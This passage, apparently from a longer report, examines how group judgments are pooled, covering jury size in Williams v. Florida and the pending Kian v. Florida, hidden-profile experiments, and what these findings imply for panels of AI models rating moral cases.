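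Competent people agree because they choose the same correct answer, while incompetent people's mistakes are spread across the options. Suppose three people each choose one of three options. If they are guessing, they all agree 11 percent of the time. If each has an 80 percent chance of being right and otherwise errs at random, they all agree 51 percent of the time, more than four times as often. With only two options, guessers all agree 25 percent of the time and the competent group 52 percent, only about twice as often. A unanimous yes-or-no verdict is therefore weaker evidence of competence than a unanimous choice among several options.

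Pfänder and colleagues simulated groups of many sizes and levels of ability, and in all of them agreement was a sign that an answer was correct and that the people giving it were competent. It was a weaker sign of competence than of correctness, because an incompetent person can be right by luck.

The argument assumes that people reach their answers independently and do not share a bias. Pfänder and colleagues give the example of Christian theologians who agreed that the Earth was about six thousand years old. Anyone who believed that the theologians had reached this figure independently would have had reason to think them competent. Agreement is not good evidence of competence when people share a bias, because the bias pulls incompetent people toward the same wrong answer.

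Rich and poor respondents in the Texas county ranked the cases almost identically, so a bias peculiar to one income group cannot explain the ranking, though a bias common to the whole county could. Models from rival companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement within a model panel is weaker evidence of competence than agreement between these respondents.

People who read a panel's verdict may give too much weight to its members' agreement. Pfänder and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,197 British participants. In one, participants saw three experts' predictions of a share price and rated their accuracy from 1 to 7. Close agreement raised the rating by 1.88 points when the experts had no stake in the outcome. When all three owned the share and stood to gain if others believed in a particular price, agreement around that price still raised the rating by 0.89 points, although it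 was almost no evidence of accuracy.

### Weighting models by reliability

A plain average gives every model equal influence. Yuan and colleagues instead estimate each model's reliability from the models' scores. Their 2025 study started with Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all since superseded. Each model scored from 0 to 1 how acceptable the conduct in an AITA story was under five moral theories, including utilitarianism (judging acts by their consequences) and deontology (judging them by duties).

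The method assumes that each act is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given theory, and that each model has one typical score for acceptable acts and another for unacceptable ones. The researchers start with rough values for these scores and use them to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable. They then use those probabilities to recalculate the typical scores, and repeat both steps until the figures barely change. A model has more influence if its two typical scores are far apart and its actual scores stay close to them.

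Even a bounded scale does not give models a common reference point. In these results, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.55 on acceptable conduct and 0.27 on unacceptable conduct, while GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 and 0.42. A score of 0.48 therefore points toward "acceptable" from GPT-3.5 and toward "unacceptable" from GPT-4o mini, but a plain average treats the two scores as the same opinion.

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under plain averaging, the fake model agreed with the combined verdict more than any real model did, presumably because the real models' scores clustered near the middle and its extreme scores pulled the average to one side, as Galton warned a crank's estimate could. The reliability weights removed nearly all of its influence.

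A random judge is easy to detect, however, because its errors are unrelated to the other models' errors. The calculation assumes that the models' scores are independent given the right label, so if three of four models share a mistake, it counts them as three separate pieces of evidence and marks the fourth as unreliable. The procedure cannot detect this because it compares the models only with their own consensus. The models may also have shared a bias from GPT-4o mini, which summarised every story before they scored it.

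Yuan and colleagues then retrained the outlier, Llama 2, by adjusting how it represents the words for the two theories on which it agreed least with the other models. Its agreement with the consensus on deontology rose from 38 to 59 on a 100-point scale. This improved Llama 2 only if the consensus was right; otherwise, it removed a dissenting vote from the panel. The same method failed on a panel of four Llama models, which agreed too little to provide a clear target. The researchers count this in the method's favour, since it "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists".

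Current models may have the opposite problem of agreeing too much. The three models that Machidon and colleagues tested gave more similar reasons than human annotators did, and Russo and colleagues found that models settled on one verdict where Reddit commenters were split. Neither study averaged numerical ratings, but the same uniformity in ratings would make a panel's average look more precise than it is. If five models rate an act 4.8, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 and 5.0 out of 6, the usual margin of error for their mean is about 0.1. If the public's average is 3.5, the panel's mean is 1.4 points above it, and the spread of the five scores would not reveal that gap.

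## Six jurors or twelve: the effect of group size

Larger panels give steadier verdicts when their members err independently, but this doesn't settle how much a few extra members help in practice, a question American courts have had to answer for juries. Most states try serious crimes before twelve jurors, while six states, including Florida, allow fewer in at least some cases. The U.S. Supreme Court permitted smaller juries in *Williams v. Florida* (1970), partly because the justices believed that juries of six and twelve behave alike. Researchers have been testing that belief since, and the Court is now reconsidering the decision.

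### The evidence in Williams v. Florida

The Sixth Amendment to the Constitution guarantees "an impartial jury" without specifying its size. The justices accepted that juries had traditionally had twelve members but called the number a "historical accident". They reasoned that a jury's purpose is to put the common sense of a group of laypeople between the accused and the accuser, so a jury of six was acceptable if it did that as well as a jury of twelve. It had to represent the community, discuss the case properly, give a minority a fair chance against the majority and reach verdicts as reliable as those of twelve jurors.

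The Court wrote that the few existing experiments showed "no discernible difference" in results, and cited six publications. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, twelve professors who want the Court to overrule the decision, reviewed all six in *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*. They are not neutral, but their account of the citations is damning.

None of the six publications reported an experiment. The first gave the impressions of a judge who had presided over land-condemnation trials with five jurors, and the second repeated a dean's opinion. The third covered 43 civil cases in Massachusetts, but its evidence was that a court clerk and three lawyers had noticed no difference. The fourth summarised the third. The fifth announced a future test in New Jersey, and the sixth discussed how much money smaller juries might save.

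Courtroom impressions would also miss the main difference that sampling theory predicts, because a lawyer sees each case tried only once, by one jury. Small juries should give the same average award as large ones, but their awards should vary more widely around it. According to figures that Calabresi and colleagues cite from Hans and Vidmar's *Judging the Jury* (1986), more than two-thirds of twelve-person juries would set damages close to the community's average, compared with half of six-person juries, and the smaller juries would be four times as likely to go to an extreme. These figures roughly match the theory, in which doubling the number of jurors divides the spread of their average by √2, or about 1.4.

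Larger juries should give more consistent moral ratings for the same reason. By the approximate formula for pooled ratings, the correlation of 0.89 between the Texas juries' punishment ratings would fall to about 0.80 for juries of six, a moderate loss of consistency.

### What changes with size

Better evidence came after the decision. Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, pooled 17 studies comparing juries of six and twelve, with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer, hung more often and possibly recalled testimony more accurately. Judging by these totals, only about one in five of the juries had twelve members.

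The research covers both real juries and mock juries, whose members decide a case for an experiment. The distinction matters little for representation, since a random draw works the same way in both, but it matters more for deliberation time and hung juries. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, and an experimenter may stop them after an hour or two, so a deadlock in a laboratory is not quite equivalent to one in court.

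None of the four differences is a difference in accuracy. Better recall should help more with questions of fact than with questions of blame. Longer discussion and a wider mix of members could improve a verdict or merely change it. In *Brief for Petitioner*, Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues argue that smaller juries convict more innocent people, quoting a 1978 Supreme Court opinion that refers to "statistical studies". This is much weaker support than a count of wrongful convictions would be, but such a count is hard to make because researchers seldom know for certain which real defendants were guilty.

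### The chance of having an ally

The clearest argument for larger juries is that they are more likely to include people with minority views. Suppose 10 percent of people hold some view and a court draws jurors at random. Each juror has a 0.9 chance of not holding the view, so the probability that at least one juror holds it is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47 for a jury of six and 1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72 for a jury of twelve.

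Also subtracting the chance that exactly one juror holds the view gives the chance that two or more do. For six jurors, the chance of exactly one is 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵ = 0.35, which leaves 11 percent. For twelve, it is 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ = 0.38, which leaves 34 percent.

| Share of people with the view | At least one in 6 | At least one in 12 | At least two in 6 | At least two in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
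| 10% | 47% | 72% | 11% | 34% |
| One in six | 67% | 89% | 26% | 62% |
| 25% | 82% | 97% | 47% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% | over 99% | 89% | over 99% |

The 10 percent example, which Calabresi and colleagues also use, is close to the most favourable one for larger juries. The gap between six and twelve jurors in the chance of having at least one supporter peaks at 25 percentage points, when about 11 percent of people hold the view. The gap is much smaller for a view that half the community holds, which will almost always be present on either jury, and for a view that only 1 percent hold, which appears on 6 percent of six-person juries and 11 percent of twelve-person ones.

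Because lawyers strike some candidates, the arithmetic needs checking against real juries. Calabresi and colleagues report a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, by Diamond, one of the brief's authors. Black people made up 25 percent of the jury pool. They were absent from 28.1 percent of the six-person juries and 2.1 percent of the twelve-person juries, compared with 18 and 3 percent under random drawing. Hispanic people made up 8.1 percent of the pool and were absent from 66.3 percent of the six-person juries and 40.4 percent of the twelve-person juries, compared with 60 and 36 percent under random drawing. The arithmetic is only approximately right, but the real gaps between six- and twelve-person juries were at least as large as the predicted ones. Opinions are harder to check this way, because courts do not record what jurors think before a trial.

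The same arithmetic undermines another assumption in *Williams*, that what matters to outvoted jurors is the proportion of the jury against them. On that view, a lone dissenter in a 5–1 split would be in much the same position as two dissenters in a 10–2 split. Calabresi and colleagues object that the research cited by the Court found the opposite. The psychologist Solomon Asch, for example, found that people resist a majority much better with one ally than alone. Kalven and Zeisel similarly concluded in *The American Jury* (1966) that jurors who held out to the end seemed to need "companionship at the beginning of deliberations".

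If a sixth of the community disagrees with the rest, the average split is 5–1 on a six-person jury and 10–2 on a twelve-person jury. But only 26 percent of six-person juries would have two or more dissenters, compared with 62 percent of twelve-person juries. Similarly, a juror whose view 10 percent of people share has a 41 percent chance of finding at least one ally among five colleagues and a 69 percent chance among eleven.

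A larger jury makes a dissenting juror more likely to have an ally, whether that juror wants to acquit or convict, so protecting dissenters does not in itself favour the defendant. The calculation includes everyone who holds a given view, though some of them may never mention it.

### Florida's case for six

In *Brief in Opposition*, Florida's lawyers Uthmeier, Terenzio and Mollica (2026) argue that the evidence since *Williams* is at most mixed. They cite an article by Mukhopadhaya (2003) on free riding, in which jurors pay less attention because they expect the others to do so. If that effect is strong enough, a larger jury can be less accurate than a small one. They also cite research by Fay and colleagues and by Waller and colleagues suggesting that a few outgoing people are more likely to dominate a large group. Calabresi and colleagues concede that speaking time is more evenly distributed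 on small juries. A twelve-person jury may therefore include a minority view that the other members barely hear.

Hung juries offer a more direct test. If twelve jurors are more likely than six to include a determined holdout, juries of twelve should hang more often. Uthmeier and colleagues cite Luppi and Parisi's *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (2013), which collects studies showing no significant difference. Saks and Marti did find one, but the two findings can be reconciled. If each juror independently had a 0.5 percent chance of being immovable, about 3 percent of six-person juries and 6 percent of twelve-person juries would hang. A study would need about 750 juries of each size to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference, so smaller studies would often miss it.

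Still, the paradox is a reason to be cautious about predicting what a jury will do from who sits on it. Dissenters can give in, and the odds that a dissenter will have an ally do not show how often this happens.

Uthmeier and colleagues also compare conviction rates. Between 2017 and 2019, Florida juries convicted in 72 to 74 percent of felony trials. The rate was 74 to 75 percent in New York, 78 to 81 percent in Texas and 84 to 86 percent in California, all of which use twelve jurors. These figures are good evidence against the claim that small juries convict nearly everybody. They are poor evidence that size has no effect, because the rates in New York and California differ by about ten points with juries of the same size. Something else, perhaps the kinds of case that go to trial, must account for much of the variation. Identical conviction rates would also not prove that the verdicts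 were equally consistent, because juries could convict more innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones without changing the total.

Florida's lawyers cite Guerra and colleagues (2020), who concluded that unanimous six-person juries are one way to get accurate verdicts while keeping juries functioning well. The finding is relevant to Florida because the state requires unanimity. Neither side has shown from real trials that either size of jury reaches the right verdict more often.

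### Kian v. Florida

The dispute is back before the U.S. Supreme Court, which agreed on 15 June 2026 to decide whether Hamed Kian, a chiropractor, was entitled to twelve jurors (*Kian v. Florida*, 2026). Kian treated patients after Florida had suspended his licence, and a jury of six unanimously convicted him on five counts, each carrying up to five years in prison. He accepted the jury at trial and objected to its size only on appeal.

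On 9 November the Court allowed the federal government to join the oral argument, according to Law360's *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*. The U.S. Supreme Court's calendar *For the Session Beginning November 30, 2026* (2026), which runs to 9 December, does not list the case, so the justices will probably not hear it before 2027.

The Court could rule for either side without deciding whether six people judge as well as twelve, because both sides make arguments that don't depend on the answer. Eisinger and colleagues, who represent Kian, argue first that "jury" meant twelve people when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment, and only second from research on group behaviour. Uthmeier and colleagues reply that traditional juries also consisted of male landowners from the county where the crime took place, and that nobody thinks the Constitution preserved those requirements.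 They also warn that overruling *Williams* would endanger about 5,000 Florida convictions now on appeal.

The Supreme Court has avoided the question before. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), it ruled that a jury of five was too small. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion reviewed research that mostly compared juries of six with juries of twelve and concluded that the smaller juries performed worse, but it still reaffirmed that six jurors were enough. According to Calabresi and colleagues, Blackmun's law clerk had told him that the research showed *Williams* to be wrong. Blackmun replied that the decision was "on the books", but he worried that the next case would be about four jurors, and then three.

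Another justice, Lewis Powell, wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". Mathematically, no jury size stands out as the place to draw it. A view that 10 percent of people hold is present on 41 percent of five-person juries and 47 percent of six-person juries, and each further seat raises that percentage by slightly less than the one before.

### Extra seats on a model panel

Enlarging a jury helps because each added juror is a new draw from a varied population. Adding models to a panel helps much less. At the error correlation in Kohli's panel, going from six models to twelve raises the effective votes only from about 2.0 to 2.3. With Kohli's estimates for people, the same change would raise a human panel's effective votes from 3.3–4.3 to 4.3–6.4. Those estimates probably understate how correlated people's errors are, but the human panel would still gain more unless its true correlation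 were close to the models'.

The gain may be even smaller on moral cases. Machidon and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.56. If that held for larger panels, going from six members to twelve would raise the number of effective votes from 1.6 to 1.7.

Correlation also makes a minority view appear less often. Suppose each model takes a certain position in 10 percent of cases. In 39 percent of cases all members of the panel copy one shared opinion, and in the rest they answer independently. At least one member then takes the position 32 percent of the time on a panel of six and 48 percent on a panel of twelve. If members always answered independently, the figures would be 47 and 72 percent. If the chance that a model takes the position instead varies gradually from case to case, the same correlation can give figures as low as 26 and 33 percent.

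A model that dissents is more likely to have an ally than an independent juror who dissents. In the copying example, a dissenter on a panel of six has an ally 64 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent if the panelists are independent. But much of this agreement comes from the shared opinion, so the second dissenter often repeats the first one's view and adds little evidence that it is right.

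Twelve independent runs of a single model sample only that model's own range of answers. If the model takes a certain position one time in ten, there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of the twelve runs will produce it, just as with jurors. But more runs cannot produce a position the model never takes. Extra runs may therefore add very little on the dilemmas that divide people most evenly, where Russo and colleagues often saw a model settle on one verdict.

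The other effects of jury size apply to panels of models to different degrees. A large jury may remember more testimony because different jurors forget different parts. Models that receive the full transcript all have the same record, although they may overlook different details in a long one. Members can free ride only if they know that others are working on the case, so a model that judges alone and whose prompt doesn't mention a panel cannot react to the panel's size. If the prompt does mention other members, developers could test for free riding by telling the same model that it is one of three or one of twelve and comparing how thoroughly it examines the evidence.

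Courts must leave a jury's mix of opinions largely to chance, so the number of jurors matters a great deal. A developer assembling a panel of AI models can run the candidates on test cases beforehand and find positions that many people hold but none of the models takes. Adding one member, model or person, that takes those positions would widen the panel's range of views more than adding six that agree with the rest.

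## Discussion as a way of pooling information

A vote or an average can use only the verdicts that members already hold, while discussion can also bring out facts and arguments that only some of them have. In the case of the woman who killed her partner with a kitchen knife, one juror might remember a neighbour's testimony about breaking glass, and another might notice that the partner was standing between her and the only door. Jurors who change their verdicts on hearing this have learned something about the case. Discussion can also lead jurors to weigh the same facts differently, for example if they come to think a frightened person deserves more leeway.

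### Facts that only one member knows

Psychologists study pooling with an exercise called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenter gives some facts to every member of a group and other facts to one member each. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining the facts they hold individually.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) uses an evacuation exercise. Four people must decide whether to send residents across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked North Hill's walking trails.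 Each person has one further fact.

| Member | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck |

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the other two mean that the tunnel is probably impassable. That leaves North Hill, which also has a driveway. But none of these facts is alarming enough by itself to make the person who knows it reject either town, so a vote without discussion would almost certainly pick the wrong place.

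Across this and two similar exercises, people chose correctly 12.5 percent of the time before discussion and 38.5 percent afterwards. People who had all the facts from the start chose correctly 60.4 percent of the time. Discussion therefore recovered about half of the accuracy lost by splitting the facts.

Groups dwell on what everyone knows partly because more people can mention it. Suppose each of four members has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, while a private fact, known to only one member, comes up with probability 0.3. If each member has one private fact, all four come up less than 1 percent of the time. Other members can also confirm a shared fact but not a private one. If the shared facts have led everyone to the same option, there seems to be little reason to keep talking.

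In a clinical ethics consultation, the relevant facts can easily be divided among the participants. A nurse may have heard the patient say one night that she never wanted a ventilator, and a social worker may know that the son who speaks for the family has not seen her in years. Each may think their own fact too minor to raise until they hear the other's.

### Evidence first or votes first

In research on mock juries published in 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished evidence-driven juries from verdict-driven ones. An evidence-driven jury goes through the testimony and tries to agree on a story of what happened before taking its first vote. A verdict-driven jury votes early, and its members then cite evidence for the side they have taken.

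In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Twelve (not so) angry men*, the psychologists Lorraine Hope and Bridget Waller write that fewer jurors speak in verdict-driven discussions, which consist largely of jurors stating which verdict they prefer. An early vote would be especially harmful in the evacuation exercise, because it would show the members that they all favoured the same town, and the member who knew about the dam would then have no obvious reason to mention it.

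Still, when juries choose their own procedure, a difference between those that vote early and those that vote later would be weak evidence about the effect of voting early. A jury that thinks the case is simple may vote at once and also have less to discuss. A fair test would assign the procedure at random.

### Racially mixed juries

Jurors all hear the same testimony, so their private information is mainly their own experience and details that others missed. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, tested whether racially mixed juries would share more of this information. He recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty, and formed 29 six-person mock juries. Fifteen had four White and two Black members, and fourteen were all White. Each jury watched a 30-minute summary of the real trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault, then had up to an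 hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Length in minutes | 50.7 | 38.5 |

Black jurors' contributions explain little of the difference in case facts between mixed and all-White juries, although they did raise more issues about race. White jurors introduced an average of 5.3 facts each on mixed juries, compared with 4.3 on all-White juries, while Black jurors introduced 4.7. White jurors also made fewer errors on mixed juries. Sommers suggests that they processed the evidence more carefully because sitting on a mixed jury made them wary of prejudice, but he did not test that explanation.

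The mixed juries may have covered more facts partly because they talked for longer, since they discussed slightly fewer facts per minute than the all-White juries. The mixed juries' accuracy is more impressive, because a longer discussion gives people more chances to make mistakes.

The topics that jurors let each other discuss also matter. In five of the all-White juries someone mentioned racism, and each time another juror objected that it was not a proper topic. Jurors raised that objection in only two of the nine mixed juries where racism came up.

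The experiment cannot show whether better discussion led to better verdicts. Only one of the 29 juries convicted, while 16 acquitted and 12 had not agreed when the hour ended. Part of the effect of racial mix on jurors' opinions also came before any discussion, so an exchange of information cannot explain that part. After White jurors had seen the rest of their jury but before they had talked, 34 percent of those on mixed juries favoured conviction, compared with 51 percent of those on all-White juries.

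### Who does the talking

A fact can't help a group if the person who knows it stays silent. Hope and Waller cite earlier findings that the three most talkative jurors take up half of the discussion and that as many as a quarter of jurors say nothing. If everyone on a jury of twelve spoke equally, any three would take up a quarter of the discussion. If three of the twelve stay silent, and four jurors chosen at random each know a different crucial fact, the chance that all four speak is about 25 percent.

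Waller, Hope and other researchers tried a simple remedy by having some twelve-person mock juries discuss the case in three groups of four with changing membership. Jurors in the smaller groups said they contributed more and felt less inhibited than jurors who talked as a group of twelve. The researchers did not show that the verdicts were any better.

Research boards have quiet members too. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied IRB meetings at eight leading American medical centres. The chair and the primary reviewers assigned to present each proposal contributed substantially to the discussion, but other members said little. Candilis and colleagues infer that smaller boards might review research equally well. This inference assumes that the quiet members had nothing to add, which a count of who spoke cannot establish. Silence can also be harmless because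 some proposals are routine, as *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out.

A member's assigned task seems to affect how much they say. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, found that lay members were less active than their colleagues when they served as secondary reviewers, but played a much greater role when they had no assigned part in the review. How much members say also varies with profession and gender. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 49 meetings of experts who advise American regulators. In these meetings, biostatisticians spoke about 370 more words than physicians, other non-physicians about 210 fewer, and women about 190 fewer than men.

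### Models that hold different facts

Software can easily solve the problem of members who contribute little by giving every model an equal turn. A larger problem is that members of a model panel usually read the same case file, so they have no private facts to share and the panel lacks the main benefit of human discussion. Copies of one model may still produce different arguments because their output is partly random, and models from different companies may have different background knowledge.

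Developers could create private facts by giving each model different documents, but models are poor at pooling them. Li and colleagues ran 65 hidden-profile exercises with 15 models, including GPT-5 variants and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. After discussion, groups of models chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single models with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67 percent in groups and 98 percent alone with all the facts. On the three exercises that people also did, both people and GPT-4.1 did worse when the facts were split. Discussion made up for about half of that loss for people and less than a third for GPT-4.1.

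The models failed because they left facts unstated, not because they reasoned badly from them. When Li and colleagues made every model disclose all its information in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the exercises rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. Simply asking for disclosure was much less effective. In a separate test on three exercises, GPT-4.1 reached only 47 percent when the prompt told it to share all its information.

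A procedure much like an evidence-driven jury's also worked well. For two rounds, each model shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 exercises rose to 80 percent, and two Gemini 2.5 models improved from below 20 percent to above 70. These results do not isolate the effect of voting late, because the models also had to argue against the leading option. Each model also had few private facts, so asking for one or two was likely to bring out the ones that mattered.

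Hidden profiles are designed to mislead, so they exaggerate how much splitting an ordinary file hurts a group's judgment. Li and colleagues also kept only those computer-generated exercises that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided medical and disaster reports among GPT, Gemini and Qwen models. In two comparisons where all the information was reliable, the groups were 7 and 12 percent less accurate on the immediate question than a model with the full record, and 34 percent worse both times at reconstructing the whole record. A panel can therefore reach the right verdict on one question while losing facts it would need for the next.

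A panel that shares only its verdicts can miss an answer that its members' combined facts would reveal. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a simple example. One model has information about which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another has information about which type the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each model's correct estimate of the chance of a match is 50 percent, whichever type it has seen. Averaging the two estimates still gives 50 percent, but sharing the two connector types shows whether they match.

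Sharing only probabilities is enough when each fact is independent evidence about the answer, as with separate sensor readings of the same machine. It fails when facts matter only in combination, as with the river and the dam. Chu and Shen tested two Qwen3.5 models and a Gemma 4 model by having pairs of models check products against orders. Combining the models' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications gave all 60. A panel that collects only scores for blame or acceptability could lose information in the same way.

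### Models that hold the same facts

Groups can benefit from discussion even when everyone has the same information, because one member may notice something the others missed. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but the right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

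The human data came from 500 text chats among about three people each. The model groups had three members, drawn from three sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. Members answered alone, then discussed the puzzle and could revise their answers. Tak and colleagues scored each member by the share of cards they judged correctly. People's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.71, while the models' average gain ranged from 0.02 to 0.12, depending on the kind of group.

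Improving the average member is easier than improving on the best one. Human groups finished with an average score above their best member's initial score in 18 percent of chats and below it in 48 percent. The model groups finished above their own best member's initial score in 7 to 50 percent of runs and below it in 22 to 41 percent, so some did better than people by this standard.

Human and model groups differed more in how they reached their answers than in their results. When only one member had initially picked a certain card, that card nearly always reappeared in a later answer in human groups, but in model groups it often never did. Model groups also settled on an answer earlier and followed majorities more. Mixing different models raised the average gain only because it produced more varied first answers. Using models from different companies may therefore add little to a discussion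 if they would start with the same answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of a panel's improvement comes from discussion. They compared a majority vote of five copies of a small model with several forms of debate among them. Across seven sets of questions, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1 percent, the vote 76.9 percent and the best form of debate 73.8 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

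For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and the best form of debate comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76 percent. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73 percent. Debate did slightly better on medical questions, scoring up to 81.6 percent against 79.4 for voting. The results therefore show that debate seldom adds much to a vote and only sometimes does harm.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A copy's belief is like a set of ten balls, seven for the right answer and three for wrong ones. The copy answers by drawing a ball at random, so it is right 70 percent of the time. It then receives five answers, counting its own, and adds a ball for each. If the other copies hold the same belief, an average of 3.5 of the added balls are for the right answer and 1.5 for wrong ones. The copy now has an average of 10.5 right balls out of 15, which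 is still 70 percent. Any one debate may move the copy toward the truth or away from it, but the expected belief stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The calculation depends on counting every answer as one ball, however good the reasoning behind it. If sound arguments persuaded the other copies more than bad ones did, right answers would become more common. The theorem therefore describes a discussion in which members count answers and learn nothing from reasons. It cannot prove that models can't learn from reasons, but the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

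Debate among different models can also leave the correct answer in the minority. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies answered 1,754 questions and debated each one for two rounds. The models still split two to one on 39 percent of the questions, and the lone model was right in about a quarter of those splits.

### Debating moral dilemmas

None of these experiments with models posed moral questions, but Todorov, Müller and colleagues did so in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. They gave 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine to Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek model. Each model voted privately on whom a driverless car should spare. If the models disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. The models were unanimous on 36 percent of the dilemmas before debate and on 95 percent by the end.

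The researchers measured how strongly each of nine features, such as age or species, affected the choice. An effect of 0.6 for species, for example, would mean that being human rather than animal raised a group's chance of being spared by 60 percentage points. The average gap between the models' effects and those of the Moral Machine's human visitors was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 for the decisions after debate. The gap grew most for species, from 0.030 to 0.368, because the models came close to always saving humans. For age and gender, the decisions moved closer to the human pattern.

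Todorov and colleagues attribute the wider gap to debate, but some of it probably comes from turning five votes into one decision. Suppose each of five models independently spares the humans in 80 percent of dilemmas. Then 80 percent of their pooled votes favour humans, but a simple majority favours humans in 94 percent of dilemmas, even without discussion. The researchers compared the final decisions with the pooled private votes, not with the majority of those votes. Models that began in the minority were also by far the most likely to change their votes, so many of the final decisions may simply have matched the initial majority.

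Every model received the same complete list of who was at risk and whether they were crossing legally, so none had facts about the case that the others lacked. The human visitors had not discussed their answers, and people might also have moved toward simpler rules if they had, so Todorov and colleagues do not call the models' decisions after debate morally worse. They could test what the debate contributed by comparing each final decision with the majority of the five private votes, which they already recorded.

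## How discussion shifts moral verdicts

Discussion can change a group's verdict even when nobody learns a new fact about the case. For example, six people who have read the same file and each think a company deserves a fairly heavy penalty may talk and agree on a very heavy one.

Psychologists call the best-known form of this shift group polarization. After discussion, a group's average view often lies further in the direction it already leaned, so that a group slightly in favour of punishment becomes strongly in favour. The name is a little misleading because the members need not split into two camps. They may end up closer together but further from the middle.

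### Two explanations of group polarization

One explanation is that discussion exposes jurors to new arguments, mostly for the side they already favored. Suppose the jurors have together thought of six arguments for a severe penalty and three for a lenient one, but each juror has thought of only two for severity and one for leniency. Each starts with one more argument for severity than for leniency. After they share them all, each has three more, and so has more reason to be severe than before. This shift may be a sensible response to good arguments, but the arguments came from people who already leaned toward severity, and a different group might have thought of others.

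The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold the right values at least as firmly as their peers do. A juror who chose 4 on a six-point punishment scale may have considered that stern. If she finds that most of the others chose 4 or 5, she may move to 5 without hearing any arguments.

These explanations depend on different conditions, which models may not meet. The pool of arguments can shift opinion only if members bring different arguments, and Machidon and colleagues found that models' reasons overlapped more than people's did. Social comparison works only if members care how they compare with others, and it is unclear whether models have anything equivalent to that concern. Developers could test the two effects separately by showing members of some panels only each other's ratings and members of other panels only each other's arguments.

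### Higher awards and more acquittals

After comparing outrage ratings with dollar awards, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade studied how deliberation changes both. For *Deliberating about Dollars* (2000), they ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in all. A jury's award was systematically higher than the median of the sums its members had favoured beforehand, an effect the researchers call the severity shift.

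Sunstein and colleagues propose that discussion raises jury awards because of a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Majority voting cannot explain the increase, because by Galton's argument a jury that simply voted on amounts would end up at the median.

Averaging may also contribute. If six jurors favour $100,000, $200,000, $300,000, $500,000, $1 million and $5 million, their median is $400,000 but their mean is about $1.2 million. A jury that averaged these figures would award about three times the median, even if no juror had persuaded another.

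Discussion raised high punishment ratings and lowered low ones, which is ordinary group polarization. It also made dollar awards even more erratic. A panel that discusses a case before naming a sum therefore needs a bounded scale at least as much as a panel that only averages its members' judgments.

In criminal cases, discussion tends to push verdicts toward leniency. MacCoun and Kerr (1988), in *Asymmetric influence in mock jury deliberation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that factions favouring acquittal were reliably more influential than factions of similar size favouring conviction. They then ran two experiments with four-person groups that began evenly split. This is a good test because neither side has a majority, so majority influence can't explain a consistent tilt in the verdicts.

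The first experiment tested whether the tilt toward acquittal was peculiar to college students, who made up most mock juries. It was just as large among members of the local community. In the second experiment, some participants received the criminal standard of proof (beyond a reasonable doubt) and others received the civil standard (more likely than not). Groups leaned toward acquittal under the criminal standard, but neither side had an advantage under the civil standard.

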